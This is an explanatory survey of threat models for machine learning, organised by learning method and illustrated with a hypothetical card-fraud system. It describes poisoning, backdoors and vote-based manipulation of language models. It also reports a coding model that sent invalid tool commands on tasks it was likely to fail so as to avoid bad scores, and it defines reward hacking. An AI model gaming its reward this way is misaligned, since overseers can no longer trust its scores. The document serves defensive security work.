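# Threat models for machine learning by learning method: supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

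## Learning methods and the parts of a threat model

Machine learning builds software from examples or experience instead of hand-written rules. Engineers choose a general form for the program (the model). A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until its outputs fit some form of guidance, called the learning signal. This signal can be labels that people have attached to data, regularities in the data, or rewards for good behaviour.

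Anyone who can alter the learning signal can alter the model trained on it, and some people have good reason to try when the model decides which payments go through or which emails reach an inbox. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, to work on spam filters in 2004. That work showed that a few careful changes to an email could get it past a filter and still leave it readable.

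A threat model states what the owner of a system wants to protect, who might attack it, what the attackers want, know and can change, and how they could succeed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a security claim is falsifiable only if it comes with a threat model. For example, a tester could refute the claim "Our fraud filter still catches 95% of fraud when an outsider controls 500 training labels", but "Our fraud filter is robust" is too vague to refute. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker intended. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that this rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

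Most of the terms below come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Four learning signals

A hypothetical payment company wants software that stops fraudulent card payments. Its engineers could build it with any of the four learning methods.

In **supervised learning**, every training example comes with an answer, called a label. The data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and training fits a function f so that f(xᵢ) ≈ yᵢ. For the payment company, x describes a payment (amount, merchant, time, device) and y is an investigator's verdict, "fraud" or "legitimate". This is classification, because the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Predicting a quantity, such as the expected loss, is regression. Engineers can also use labels to test the model, by holding back some of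 the pairs and counting its mistakes on them. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021), in *Odyssey*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, describe getting enough accurate labels as a major hurdle in practice.

**Semi-supervised learning** is a response to that shortage (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*). The data are labelled pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) plus unlabelled examples xₙ₊₁, …, xₙ₊ₘ, where m is usually much larger than n. The payment company might have verdicts on 10,000 payments and none on another 50 million. One common method, described by Winder and colleagues, first groups all the examples by similarity. If the labelled payments in a group nearly all have the same verdict, the rest of the group is given that verdict too. If a group contains too few labels, a person labels a few of its examples, chosen at random. An ordinary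 supervised algorithm then trains on the enlarged set. In other versions, the model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on those predictions, which are called pseudo-labels. Either way, payments that nobody has checked affect how the system treats later ones.

**Unsupervised learning** uses only the examples x₁, …, xₙ, without labels. Training looks for structure, for instance by grouping the examples into clusters or estimating how common each kind of example is. A fraud system could learn a density p(x) over payments and flag any payment with p(x) below a threshold. It would be using unusualness as a proxy for fraud. Winder and colleagues point out that the problem is less precisely defined than in supervised learning, and that accuracy is harder to evaluate because engineers have no held-out labels and must rely on other statistics.

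Its modern large-scale form is **self-supervised learning**, in which the targets come from the data itself. The training procedure hides part of each example x and teaches the model to predict it: f(visible part of x) ≈ hidden part of x. With text, the hidden part is often the next word, and training for large language models begins this way. The payment company could instead train a model to predict each customer's next purchase from the earlier ones. Developers usually run this stage on a vast unlabelled data set (pre-training) and then adapt the model to a particular job with a smaller data set, often a labelled one (fine-tuning).

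**Reinforcement learning** replaces the fixed data set with a loop in which an agent interacts with an environment. At step t the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ₊₁, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual formal version, a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, P gives the probability of each next state, and R is the reward function that scores each step. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. The agent is trained to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). In the fraud system, the state would be a payment and the account's recent history, and the actions would be to approve the payment, decline it or ask the customer for a code. The engineers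 might set a reward of +1 for approving an honest payment and −50 for approving a fraudulent one.

Those numbers are the only information the agent receives about what the company wants. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the designer writes a reward function instead of specifying the goal itself, and that maximising the reward should achieve the goal. An agent may score well on the reward as written and still fail its designer's purpose, which is called reward hacking and needs no attacker. The environment also matters, because engineers often cannot use an untrained agent on real customers and so train it in a simulation that someone has to build.

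The policy in reinforcement learning corresponds to the model in the other methods, while "model" traditionally refers to an agent's internal representation of its environment. Real systems also combine the methods. A chatbot typically goes through self-supervised pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, so its threat model has to cover three kinds of training signal.

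### Training and deployment

A system learns during training, and people use it on new inputs during deployment. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, divides this process further into nine stages, from data acquisition to updates, and describes training as the most critical because it establishes the system's baseline behaviour. An attacker can introduce false data months earlier, while the company is collecting and labelling data, but it takes effect only when training begins.

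Retraining makes the two stages harder to separate. If the payment company retrains its model every night, a payment that the model judges on Monday becomes a training example by Tuesday, so a thief who can only make payments has some influence over both stages. Winder and colleagues still distinguish them by the step an attack acts on. They count an attack as one on training if it works by changing how the model adjusts, however short the retraining cycle.

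### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Attackers have three broad goals. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong results that suit the attacker, as when a stolen card passes as genuine. Attacks on availability deprive legitimate users of a working service. Confidentiality is the target when somebody tries to extract what the owner meant to keep private, whether customer records from the training data or the model itself. (Vassilev and colleagues file both under "privacy".)

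Authors draw the line between integrity and availability differently. Biggio and Roli count an attack that ruins a classifier's overall accuracy as an attack on availability. Winder and colleagues use that term only for attacks that make a model run too slowly or not at all, and count bad inferences as integrity failures. The first usage fits the payment company better, since a filter that declines half of all legitimate payments is unusable even if it still runs.

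"Targeted" also has more than one meaning. For Biggio and Roli, a targeted attack aims at particular examples, such as one customer's payments, and its opposite is an indiscriminate attack. Others, including Carlini and colleagues, use the word for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer. When there are only two labels, this second meaning adds little, because each example has only one possible wrong answer.

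An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and they doubt that anyone ever attacks with none of these. For example, a thief who has never seen the fraud filter still knows that it examines payments and can guess that the amount matters. An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge by gathering similar data, training a surrogate model and designing the attack against it. The labels on published attacks can therefore be unreliable, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) notes that some research claiming a black-box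 setting actually uses a gray-box one.

A single scale of attacker knowledge and access is too coarse for attacks on training. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses "white-box" to mean full access to the model, the training data and the training process. *SoK* (2026), a review of attackers who collude, rates knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data separately. Separate ratings are more useful to the payment company, where a contractor may label thousands of training examples without having access to the model.

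A defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep small secrets, comparable to an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and nobody can work them out by querying the system.

Capability is what the attacker can change or do, as distinct from what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment and the source code, as well as the ability to query the model. Their sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning, and checking the labels does not reveal it because they are correct. The list does not mention the reward or the environment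 of a reinforcement learning agent, although a person who controls either can steer what the agent learns.

Capability also has limits, and a threat model has to state them. With no limits at all an attacker could simply overwrite the model, and no defence would be worth testing. Some limits come from the attacker's own purpose: a thief can change the size or timing of a payment, but the money still has to arrive. Biggio and Roli put the whole description of the attacker into one line:

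D* = argmax A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

D is the set of examples the attacker starts with, and Φ(D) contains every modification the attacker can make to it, so Φ represents the attacker's capability. θ is what the attacker knows. A scores how well the modified examples D′ serve the attacker's goal, and D* is the best attack available. Changing the attacker's capability, knowledge or goal changes the best attack, so two published success rates can differ widely without contradicting each other.

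### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Poisoning means changing what a system learns from so that it learns what the attacker wants it to. The attacker may add training examples, alter existing ones or change their labels. The goal may be to make the system perform badly in general or make one particular mistake.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. For example, a fraud filter with a backdoor might work normally except on payments of one exact amount. ETSI stresses that the attacker has to act twice, planting the behaviour during training and presenting the trigger during use. The attacker can plant it through poisoning, malicious training code or a pre-trained model that already contains the backdoor.

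In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer, for instance by splitting one large theft into payments that resemble weekly grocery shopping. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The attack does not affect the model's training.

### The threat-model entry

A threat model is easier to write and criticise as a set of short entries, one for each way an attacker can reach the system. Each entry has six fields. The example below is for the supervised fraud system, and its figures are invented.

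| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What tells the system during training what to become | Investigators' labels, "fraud" or "legitimate" |
| Who can change it | The person or group, and what they know | A contractor who labels disputed payments and knows the labelling rules but not the model |
| Attack budget | How much the attacker must control, as a share and as a number | 0.5% of the labels: 500 out of 100,000 |
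| Attacker's goal | Integrity, availability or confidentiality, and the specific aim | Integrity: fraud at one merchant passes as legitimate |
| Visible symptom | What the owner could notice | Disputes about that merchant rise while overall accuracy hardly moves |
| Test | An experiment that could prove the entry wrong | Flip 500 labels in a copy of the data, retrain, and measure how much fraud at that merchant passes |

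The budget needs both the percentage and the count because either can mislead alone. Half a percent sounds small and may be a few days' work for one contractor, but half a percent of a billion web pages is five million pages. The symptom has its own field because an attack on integrity can succeed without disturbing normal operation, so a company that watches only its overall accuracy may miss it. The budget is a guess until somebody runs the test. Five hundred labels might be far too few, or ten times more than the contractor needs.

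How far does the learning method determine what an attacker can do? Vassilev and colleagues hold that data poisoning applies to all learning methods, and *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes it as a threat seen almost everywhere in machine learning. But who can poison the data, what resources it takes and whether anyone would notice may still differ between methods, so one threat model with small adjustments may not serve all four fraud systems. Some of the field's main surveys also concentrate on supervised learning. Biggio and Roli restrict their framework to it and refer readers elsewhere for clustering, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists poisoning of clustering, anomaly detection and reinforcement learning among the "other domains" that it does not treat in detail. The payment company allows a direct comparison because the customers,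 the thieves and the money are the same in all four systems and only the learning signal differs.

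## Listing who can change what the system learns from

The first two fields of a threat-model entry record the learning signal and the people who can change it. Engineers fill them in by tracing the signal from its origin to the model that trains on it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019) divides model development into stages such as acquiring data, preparing it, training and deployment. Herpig's summary, *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, recommends examining these stages one at a time. The stages depend on the learning method. For example, a system that learns only after deployment has no earlier training data to poison.

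The tracing takes four steps:

1. Draw the path of the signal from its source to the model. Include every person, company and program that creates, labels, filters, scores or stores it.
2. Mark each point where someone outside the team that trains the model can write to the signal. Writing means adding, changing or removing anything the system trains on, or causing someone else to do so.
3. Record how much each writer can change between one training run and the next, as a number and as a share.
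4. Record who would notice a false entry, what they would see and how long it would take.

People can change the training data without access to the company's computers. When a cardholder disputes a payment, for example, the dispute becomes a "fraud" label in the training database.

### The path of one label

Fraud labels come mainly from a company's own investigators and from outside reports, such as notices from card issuers, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com. Investigators have time to check only a few payments. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that the true status of the rest emerges only if a customer reports a problem, perhaps days later, and that some customers rarely check their statements. If the company labels undisputed payments as legitimate, many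 of those labels mean only that nobody has reported a problem.

Blocked payments never reach this point, because a payment that did not happen cannot be disputed. They can be a large part of the traffic. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud-blocking agent at eBay on 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones (*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*).

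The path therefore includes people who can affect labels but whom a list of databases would leave out. A thief causes a purchase to be labeled "legitimate" if the cardholder doesn't notice it. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) mentions that fraudsters can also do this deliberately, by creating accounts and abandoning them to poison a data set. An account that is never used for fraud may be labeled legitimate however suspicious it looks.

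*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) argues that fraudsters usually cannot reach the training set, and that production systems process so many payments a day that even a large group would struggle to inject enough of its own to affect training. This is a good argument about the total volume of payments, but fraud labels are much scarcer. The training set in *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contained 2,136,590 payments, of which only 28,226 were labelled as fraud. Someone who controlled 282 of those labels would control about 0.013% of the data but 1% of the fraud examples. The argument also does not cover insiders and contractors, who can change labels without making any payments.

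### One fraud system built four ways

The table lists who can change what the system learns from at the hypothetical payment company in the previous section. "The team" means the engineers who train the model, so the company's own fraud analysts count as outsiders. The amounts of data and the review arrangements are invented.

| Version | Learning signal | Who outside the team can write to it | Review before training |
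|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 100,000 payments labelled "fraud" or "legitimate" | Analysts and labelling contractors; cardholders and card issuers, through disputes; merchants, through the evidence they send in a dispute | A second analyst rechecks 2% of verdicts; nobody rechecks disputes |
| Semi-supervised classifier | 1,000 labelled payments and 1,000,000 unlabelled ones | All of the above, plus anyone who can make or receive a payment, including fraudsters | Two analysts check every label; a program checks the format of the unlabelled payments |
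| Anomaly detector | The pattern of 1,000,000 past payments, with no labels | Anyone who can make or receive a payment; suppliers of data about devices and locations | A program checks the format |
| Reinforcement learning agent that sets blocking rules | Rewards based on what happens after each decision | Cardholders, through disputes; merchants; suppliers of risk scores; whoever builds the simulation or writes the reward function, if outside the team | An engineer reviews the reward code; nobody reviews individual rewards |

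The supervised classifier has the fewest people who can write directly to its training data, and the company knows most of them by name. A contractor is still a serious risk, and a greater one in the semi-supervised version, where the 500 labels from the earlier example entry would be half of the total. Checking every label twice is a sensible response, but it leaves the million unlabeled payments unchecked.

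Fraudsters, like everyone else, add to the data the anomaly detector learns from by making payments. Merchants can be fraudsters too, since Tax and colleagues list registering fake merchant accounts among the common kinds of fraud. Someone who controls both a card and a merchant account can choose the amount, time and apparent purpose of a payment, and gets most of the money back.

The agent also learns from disputes, but it receives them as rewards. A false dispute can teach it that approving an honest payment was a mistake. With the example rewards from the previous section, one false dispute cancels out the reward from fifty correct approvals.

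### When ordinary users become writers

If a company retrains its system on live data, anyone who uses the system can add to what it learns from. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it and was praising Hitler in less than a day. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

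Some of the damage came from users who found that Tay would repeat any sentence that followed the words "repeat after me". A bot that repeats a sentence has not necessarily learned from it, so the case is better evidence that public systems attract abuse than that the abuse changed Tay's training.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested the effect on training by simulating a user who could only send prompts to a language model and vote on its replies. This user asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from this user. In multiple-choice questions about invented things, such as an animal called a wag, the model then chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5%. When they asked open questions on the same subjects, it went back to its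 original answers. The attack was therefore weaker than the 51% suggests, but it still shows that votes alone can change more than a model's tone.

Users can also push a system in a bad direction without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

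The case is most useful for the fourth step, recording who would notice. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials are not an independent check, because they measure success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had contributed to the problem.

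Retraining has since become faster. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company behind the coding tool Cursor, described a system that turns users' reactions to the company's coding model into rewards. The team reports that it can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. It runs automated tests before each release, but each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from user sessions, far more than people could read.

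The payment company retrains every night, but a dispute may take a month to arrive. If the company treats undisputed payments as legitimate, one stolen-card payment could help train thirty successive models before anyone corrects its label.

### Microsoft's questions as a checklist

In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) provide review questions that cover much of this topic. They tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever supplies it. The table paraphrases the questions most relevant to the learning signal and adds what the payment company would need in order to answer them.

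| Question | What the payment company needs |
|---|---|
| Who can contribute to the training data, and which parts can outsiders influence? | A list of writers for each version of the system |
| Do you train on material that users supply, and how do you validate it? | Format checks, and a limit on how much one card, account or merchant can contribute |
| If someone tampered with the data, how would you know? | Daily counts of labels by analyst, merchant and card issuer, compared with the usual pattern |
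| Could you trace a problem to the point where it entered the data? | A record of who or what set each label, and when |
| Could you isolate the bad data and retrain, or go back to an earlier model? | Saved copies of earlier models and of the data behind each one |

The guide also asks reviewers how they would attack their data sources if they wanted to harm a competitor. Answering this is a good way to find writers missing from the diagram, because the team has to think about motive and cost.

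The questions are less helpful when the learning signal isn't a data set. None of them covers who assigns labels, who writes the reward function, which person or program grades the results, or how much a single contributor can change. The only question about reinforcement learning is whether the team uses it on "uncurated public content". The fraud agent's engineers could truthfully answer no, because payment records are private, without noticing that cardholders' disputes determine the agent's rewards.

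Microsoft's newer advice leaves this gap open. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to map where untrusted data enters a system, but concentrates on prompts, memory and the tools that an AI system can use. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers readers to the 2019 guide. A reviewer can fill the gap with a few more questions:

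- Who assigns each label, and who can overrule them?
- Who can add examples that nobody labels?
- Who writes the reward function, and who can change the information it uses?
- How much can any one contributor change before the next training run?
- Does the check on the finished model depend on the same people as the learning signal?

### Two common errors

Unlabelled data can change what a system learns, even though it has no labels to falsify. Qu and colleagues compared an eBay agent trained on both labelled payments and blocked, unlabelled ones with an agent trained only on labelled payments. They set both to catch 80% of fraud by value and measured how much of the blocked money was fraudulent. Over four months, that share was 4.7 percentage points higher for the agent that also used unlabelled payments. When both were set to catch 90% of fraud, its share was lower than the other agent's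 in three of the four months. The researchers had also changed the reward, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the unlabelled payments. Even so, the unlabelled payments affected which customers the agent would block, so anyone who can add such payments belongs on the list of writers.

The other error is to list every data source and forget the reward, or the grader that produces it. A large language model wrote the eBay agent's reward function as code. Blocked payments have no known outcome, so the code rewards a block when a separate risk model's score is above a threshold, which is 0.70 for low-risk groups of buyers and 0.45 for the riskiest group. The engineers had given the language model a table of past fraud rates by type of buyer and payment method. An inventory that listed only "payment records" would omit the risk model, the language model and the table, although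 a change to any of them could alter the agent's rewards.

Reviewers should trace the reward from the finished code rather than rely on the plans for the system. The engineers offered the language model 14 pieces of evidence about each blocked payment and expected it to use the scores from older risk models. The code it wrote used only two of the 14, and neither was a score from an older model. Reviewers could trace the reward in this case because it was a readable program.

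The agent itself can also affect which rewards it receives. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples in which their coding model sent a tool an invalid command. The model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. The researchers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A fraud agent can avoid bad scores in a similar way, because blocking a payment removes the evidence that would show whether the block was a mistake. Tax and colleagues suggest a control group as one source of unbiased labels. The payment company could let through a small random sample of the payments the agent would block, then wait to see which ones cardholders dispute. Some of them will be fraudulent, and the company would bear the loss.

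## Choosing a published taxonomy of attacks

Once the payment company knows who can change its learning signals, it has to work out what they could do with that access. A published taxonomy, a classified list of known attacks, gives the team a starting point and standard terms for its threat-model entries. The general taxonomies cover many of the same attacks but group them differently, and few group them mainly by learning method.

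### Sorting by goal, data flow or asset

Vassilev and colleagues list the learning method and the stage of learning as the first dimension for classifying attacks on predictive systems (those that produce a label or a number, such as a fraud filter). They describe the four methods covered here, as well as federated learning, in which many participants train a model jointly, and ensemble learning, which combines several models. When NIST announced the report in March 2025, it said the report covered attacks on "all viable learning methods". But the report's diagram groups attacks by the attacker's goal and then by the capability each attack requires, not by learning method. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoning of clustering and anomaly detection under types of data, as an example from cybersecurity.

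The six capabilities for predictive systems leave out rewards and training environments. The report's section on generative systems, which produce text or images, only partly fills this gap. It lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of resources such as web pages that the system reads while in use, and the ability to query the model. It also warns that poisoning can affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, because developers may collect that feedback from many people. This covers somebody who submits false ratings, but it does not clearly cover a supplier who distorts the risk scores behind a fraud agent's rewards or a contractor who builds a misleading simulation. A team could classify a change to the reward program as "source code control", one of the six predictive capabilities, but a cardholder who files false disputes changes the rewards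 without touching any code. The report also excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, so it leaves out most reward hacking.

NIST planned to update the report by Vassilev and colleagues every year, but in early December 2026 the report's web page still showed the March 2025 edition. According to a note there dated June 2025, page x of the report, where the index of attack codes begins, contains an uncorrected error, so anyone who copies a code into a threat model should check it against the main text.

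*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction in which harm flows between data and models. Poisoning goes from data to model. Membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data, goes from model to data. Copying a model using its answers goes from model to model, and removing a hidden ownership mark from an image goes from data to data. This classification helps show how one attack can assist another. For instance, poisoning can make a model fit its training examples too closely, which makes membership inference easier. A company worried about false labels might therefore also need to consider its customers' privacy.

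Wang and Luan classify poisoning along four dimensions. One is "training paradigm", but they mainly use the term for the difference between centralised and federated training, so a supervised classifier and a reinforcement learning agent trained in the same data centre would be classified the same way on this dimension. Their summary table lists poisoning as an attack on integrity only, although they write in the text that poisoning is an attack on availability when it reduces a model's overall usefulness.

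Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, start from assets, meaning anything valuable enough to protect, such as a data source, a data set or a trained model. They list the people and organisations that may supply each asset, then use that list to identify the possible attackers behind each threat. This resembles tracing a learning signal back to its writers, and it would suit the supervised fraud filter. They take their terms from the ISO/IEC 27000 series of information security standards, so a company that already follows those standards could add machine learning to its existing risk assessments. However, they limit the taxonomy to centralised supervised learning and leave the other methods to future work.

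Kawamoto and colleagues also contrast their approach with ATLAS, a framework from MITRE, Microsoft and others. As they described it in 2023, ATLAS sets out the tactics and techniques that attackers use at each stage of an actual attack. ATLAS is therefore also organized by stage, but it uses the stages of the attack rather than those of the system's development.

### Starting from the learning method

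The MITRE report by Winder and colleagues covers learning methods in more detail. It presents one lifecycle for supervised and unsupervised learning, with a separate diagram of the activities for each method, and a second lifecycle for reinforcement learning. It describes semi-supervised learning in the text. Only the reinforcement learning lifecycle includes the steps of choosing or building an environment and establishing a reward function.

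Supervised systems are vulnerable through their labels, which engineers need to train the model, test it and monitor it after deployment. If the payment company's contractor labels both the training payments and the test payments, the same false labels can appear in both, and the model would score well for repeating them. In reinforcement learning, poor performance after deployment may prompt engineers to revise the reward function or the simulation, so someone who distorts the monitoring data could lead them to make a harmful revision.

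After this careful start, the list of attacks hardly varies by method. Winder and colleagues describe five main types:

- poisoning
- evasion
- oracle attacks, which use queries to extract information about the model or its training data
- tampering, which alters a model after training
- sponge attacks, which use inputs chosen to consume unusual amounts of time or energy

They place these types on a diagram that covers only the supervised and unsupervised lifecycle. They add that poisoning in reinforcement learning still happens during training, when the attacker tries to make the agent serve the attacker's goals. Their detailed examples include an attack on clustering but none on a reinforcement learning agent. They call the division between development and deployment "the most significant" for understanding where vulnerabilities occur.

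*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, shows the same pattern more clearly. It classifies 40 common algorithms, using learning method as one of two main dimensions, and states that each method has different security-related properties. It then lists six threats and seven more specific sub-threats, but ties only one of them, label modification, to a particular learning method. Assigning that threat only to supervised learning is too narrow, since semi-supervised systems also use labels and may depend more heavily on each one.

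Some of ENISA's classifications are also doubtful. It classifies the language models GPT-3 and BERT as supervised learning, although both train mostly on text without human labels. It puts hidden Markov models, a type of statistical model for sequences, under reinforcement learning. A team that relied on these categories could overlook the web text GPT-3 learned from and search for a reward function that a hidden Markov model does not have.

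### One attack in three taxonomies

In the earlier example entry, a contractor changes 500 of the supervised system's 100,000 labels so that fraud at one merchant passes as legitimate. The table classifies this attack in three ways.

| Taxonomy | Classification | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Predictive system; attack in training; integrity; targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024); control of training data and labels | The learning method, the attacker's job and the number of labels |
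| ENISA | Poisoning; label modification; possible from data collection through to training | The goal: ruining the whole filter and protecting one merchant get the same entry |
| Wang and Luan | Data to model; poisoning; integrity; false labels; limited knowledge of the model; centralised training | The learning method, and the point at which the labels changed |

In the NIST taxonomy, "targeted poisoning" fits the contractor's attack better than "backdoor" does, because the contractor only has to change labels, after which anybody's fraud at that merchant may pass. It is not an exact fit, since Vassilev and colleagues define targeted poisoning as an attack on a few particular examples, and a busy merchant may process thousands of payments.

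The lost details affect what the company should do. The NIST code would be the same for the semi-supervised system, where those 500 labels are half of the total. ENISA's entry leads to a single recommended control, which is to use reliable sources of labels. That is sensible for both systems, but it does not help the company decide which needs it more urgently.

The problem is worse if we replace the contractor with a cardholder whose false disputes lower a reinforcement learning agent's rewards. All three taxonomies can classify this as a form of poisoning if the team treats rewards as a kind of training data. But the team has to think of the attack before classifying it, and none of the three taxonomies would prompt the team to ask who controls the rewards.

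### Learning method or access?

Researchers have long divided attacks by access and stage. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) restates an older scheme in which "causative" attacks influence the training data and "exploratory" attacks target the data that the model evaluates. The scheme also records how narrowly an attack is aimed. Surveys of a single learning method can use stages too. For example, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks as occurring either during training or when the trained system is in use.

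The case for this approach is that two people attacking the same system can pose very different risks. The contractor can change hundreds of labels in the supervised system, while a cardholder can affect only the labels on a few payments. When a system combines learning methods, it is also easier to classify attacks by stage than by method. The owner of a chatbot trained by several methods in turn can't place it under just one, but can still say whether an attack happened before or after release.

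Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, turn access into a number. The owner of a system chooses one possible attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers a questionnaire about what that person can do. Each answer becomes a score from 0 to 1. An attack's feasibility is the product of the scores for everything it requires:

F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × … × Score(fₘ)

Suppose an attack requires both the ability to alter training data and access to some feedback from the finished model. If the contractor scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the feasibility is their product, 0.40. For a cardholder who scores 0.1 and 0.5, it is 0.05. FRAME puts these results on a logarithmic scale, adjusts them to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies them by the success rate of similar attacks in published research. It then multiplies by the attack's impact to get a risk score out of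 10.

Shapira and colleagues' impact formula appears to contain a mistake. They say that impact rises with severity, but the printed formula multiplies terms of the form (1 − severity), so a more severe attack gets a lower result. Subtracting that product from 1 would make the formula match their description.

The FRAME paper reports tests on six applications, including an email security system, and strong agreement with experts. This supports FRAME as a way of ranking attacks, but it does not show that the attacker's access predicts risk better than the learning method does, because access is built into the score and the paper did not test the learning method as an alternative predictor. The success rates also come from a literature that covers some fields and attacks much more than others. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the data set, and attacks on integrity for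 over 80% of the records. When FRAME finds no close match for a system, it gradually relaxes its criteria, so an estimate for an unusual fraud detection system may be based on attacks against quite different models.

The argument for starting with the learning method is that the method determines what an attacker can do with a given kind of access. A cardholder's dispute becomes a label for the supervised classifier and a reward for the reinforcement learning agent, but has no effect on the anomaly detector. An engineer who scores "ability to alter training data" without considering the method could easily give the cardholder the wrong score.

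ENISA points out that classification has many more examples of vulnerabilities because it is the most common approach. A short list of attacks on another method may only mean that fewer people have looked for them.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tests how the learning method affects attacks on trained image classifiers while keeping everything else constant. The researchers gave four models the same architecture and trained two by supervised learning and two by reinforcement learning. One model in each pair also received adversarial training, a defence that uses altered inputs during training. They found that reinforcement learning disrupts attacks that follow the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. The learning method can therefore matter even after training has ended. However, making adversarial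 examples harder to find does not prove that there are fewer of them, and the experiment does not address poisoning.

The equivalent test for poisoning would give the same attacker the same budget against all four fraud systems. The taxonomies above are based mainly on reviews of published research and expert judgement rather than such comparisons, so it is still disputed which division predicts risk better.

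Starting with the learning method is safer than starting with risk scores, because a score can only include the kinds of access that somebody has listed. The payment company could use NIST's terms and codes, add "control of rewards" and "control of the training environment" to the capabilities, and then rank the resulting attacks by access, as FRAME does. If it leaves out those two capabilities, it may never score a cardholder's influence over the agent's rewards.

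## Supervised learning: false labels and planted examples

Engineers usually express supervised training as choosing the parameters θ that minimise an average loss over the training set D:

L(D, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is low when the model's answer for example xᵢ matches the label yᵢ and high when it does not, whether or not the label is correct. If an analyst marks a stolen-card payment "legitimate", training penalises the model for recognising the fraud. Enough correctly labelled payments of the same kind can outweigh one false label, but a flexible model can also learn the false label as an exception. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which deep networks learned completely random labels with no training errors, although they then failed on new data.

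### Poisoning as two nested problems

An attacker who wants to plant one example (x_p, y_p) has to predict what training will do with it. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, write this as a two-level optimisation:

Outer level: choose x_p to maximise L(D_val, θ*)

Inner level: θ* = argmin over θ of L(D_tr ∪ {(x_p, y_p)}, θ)

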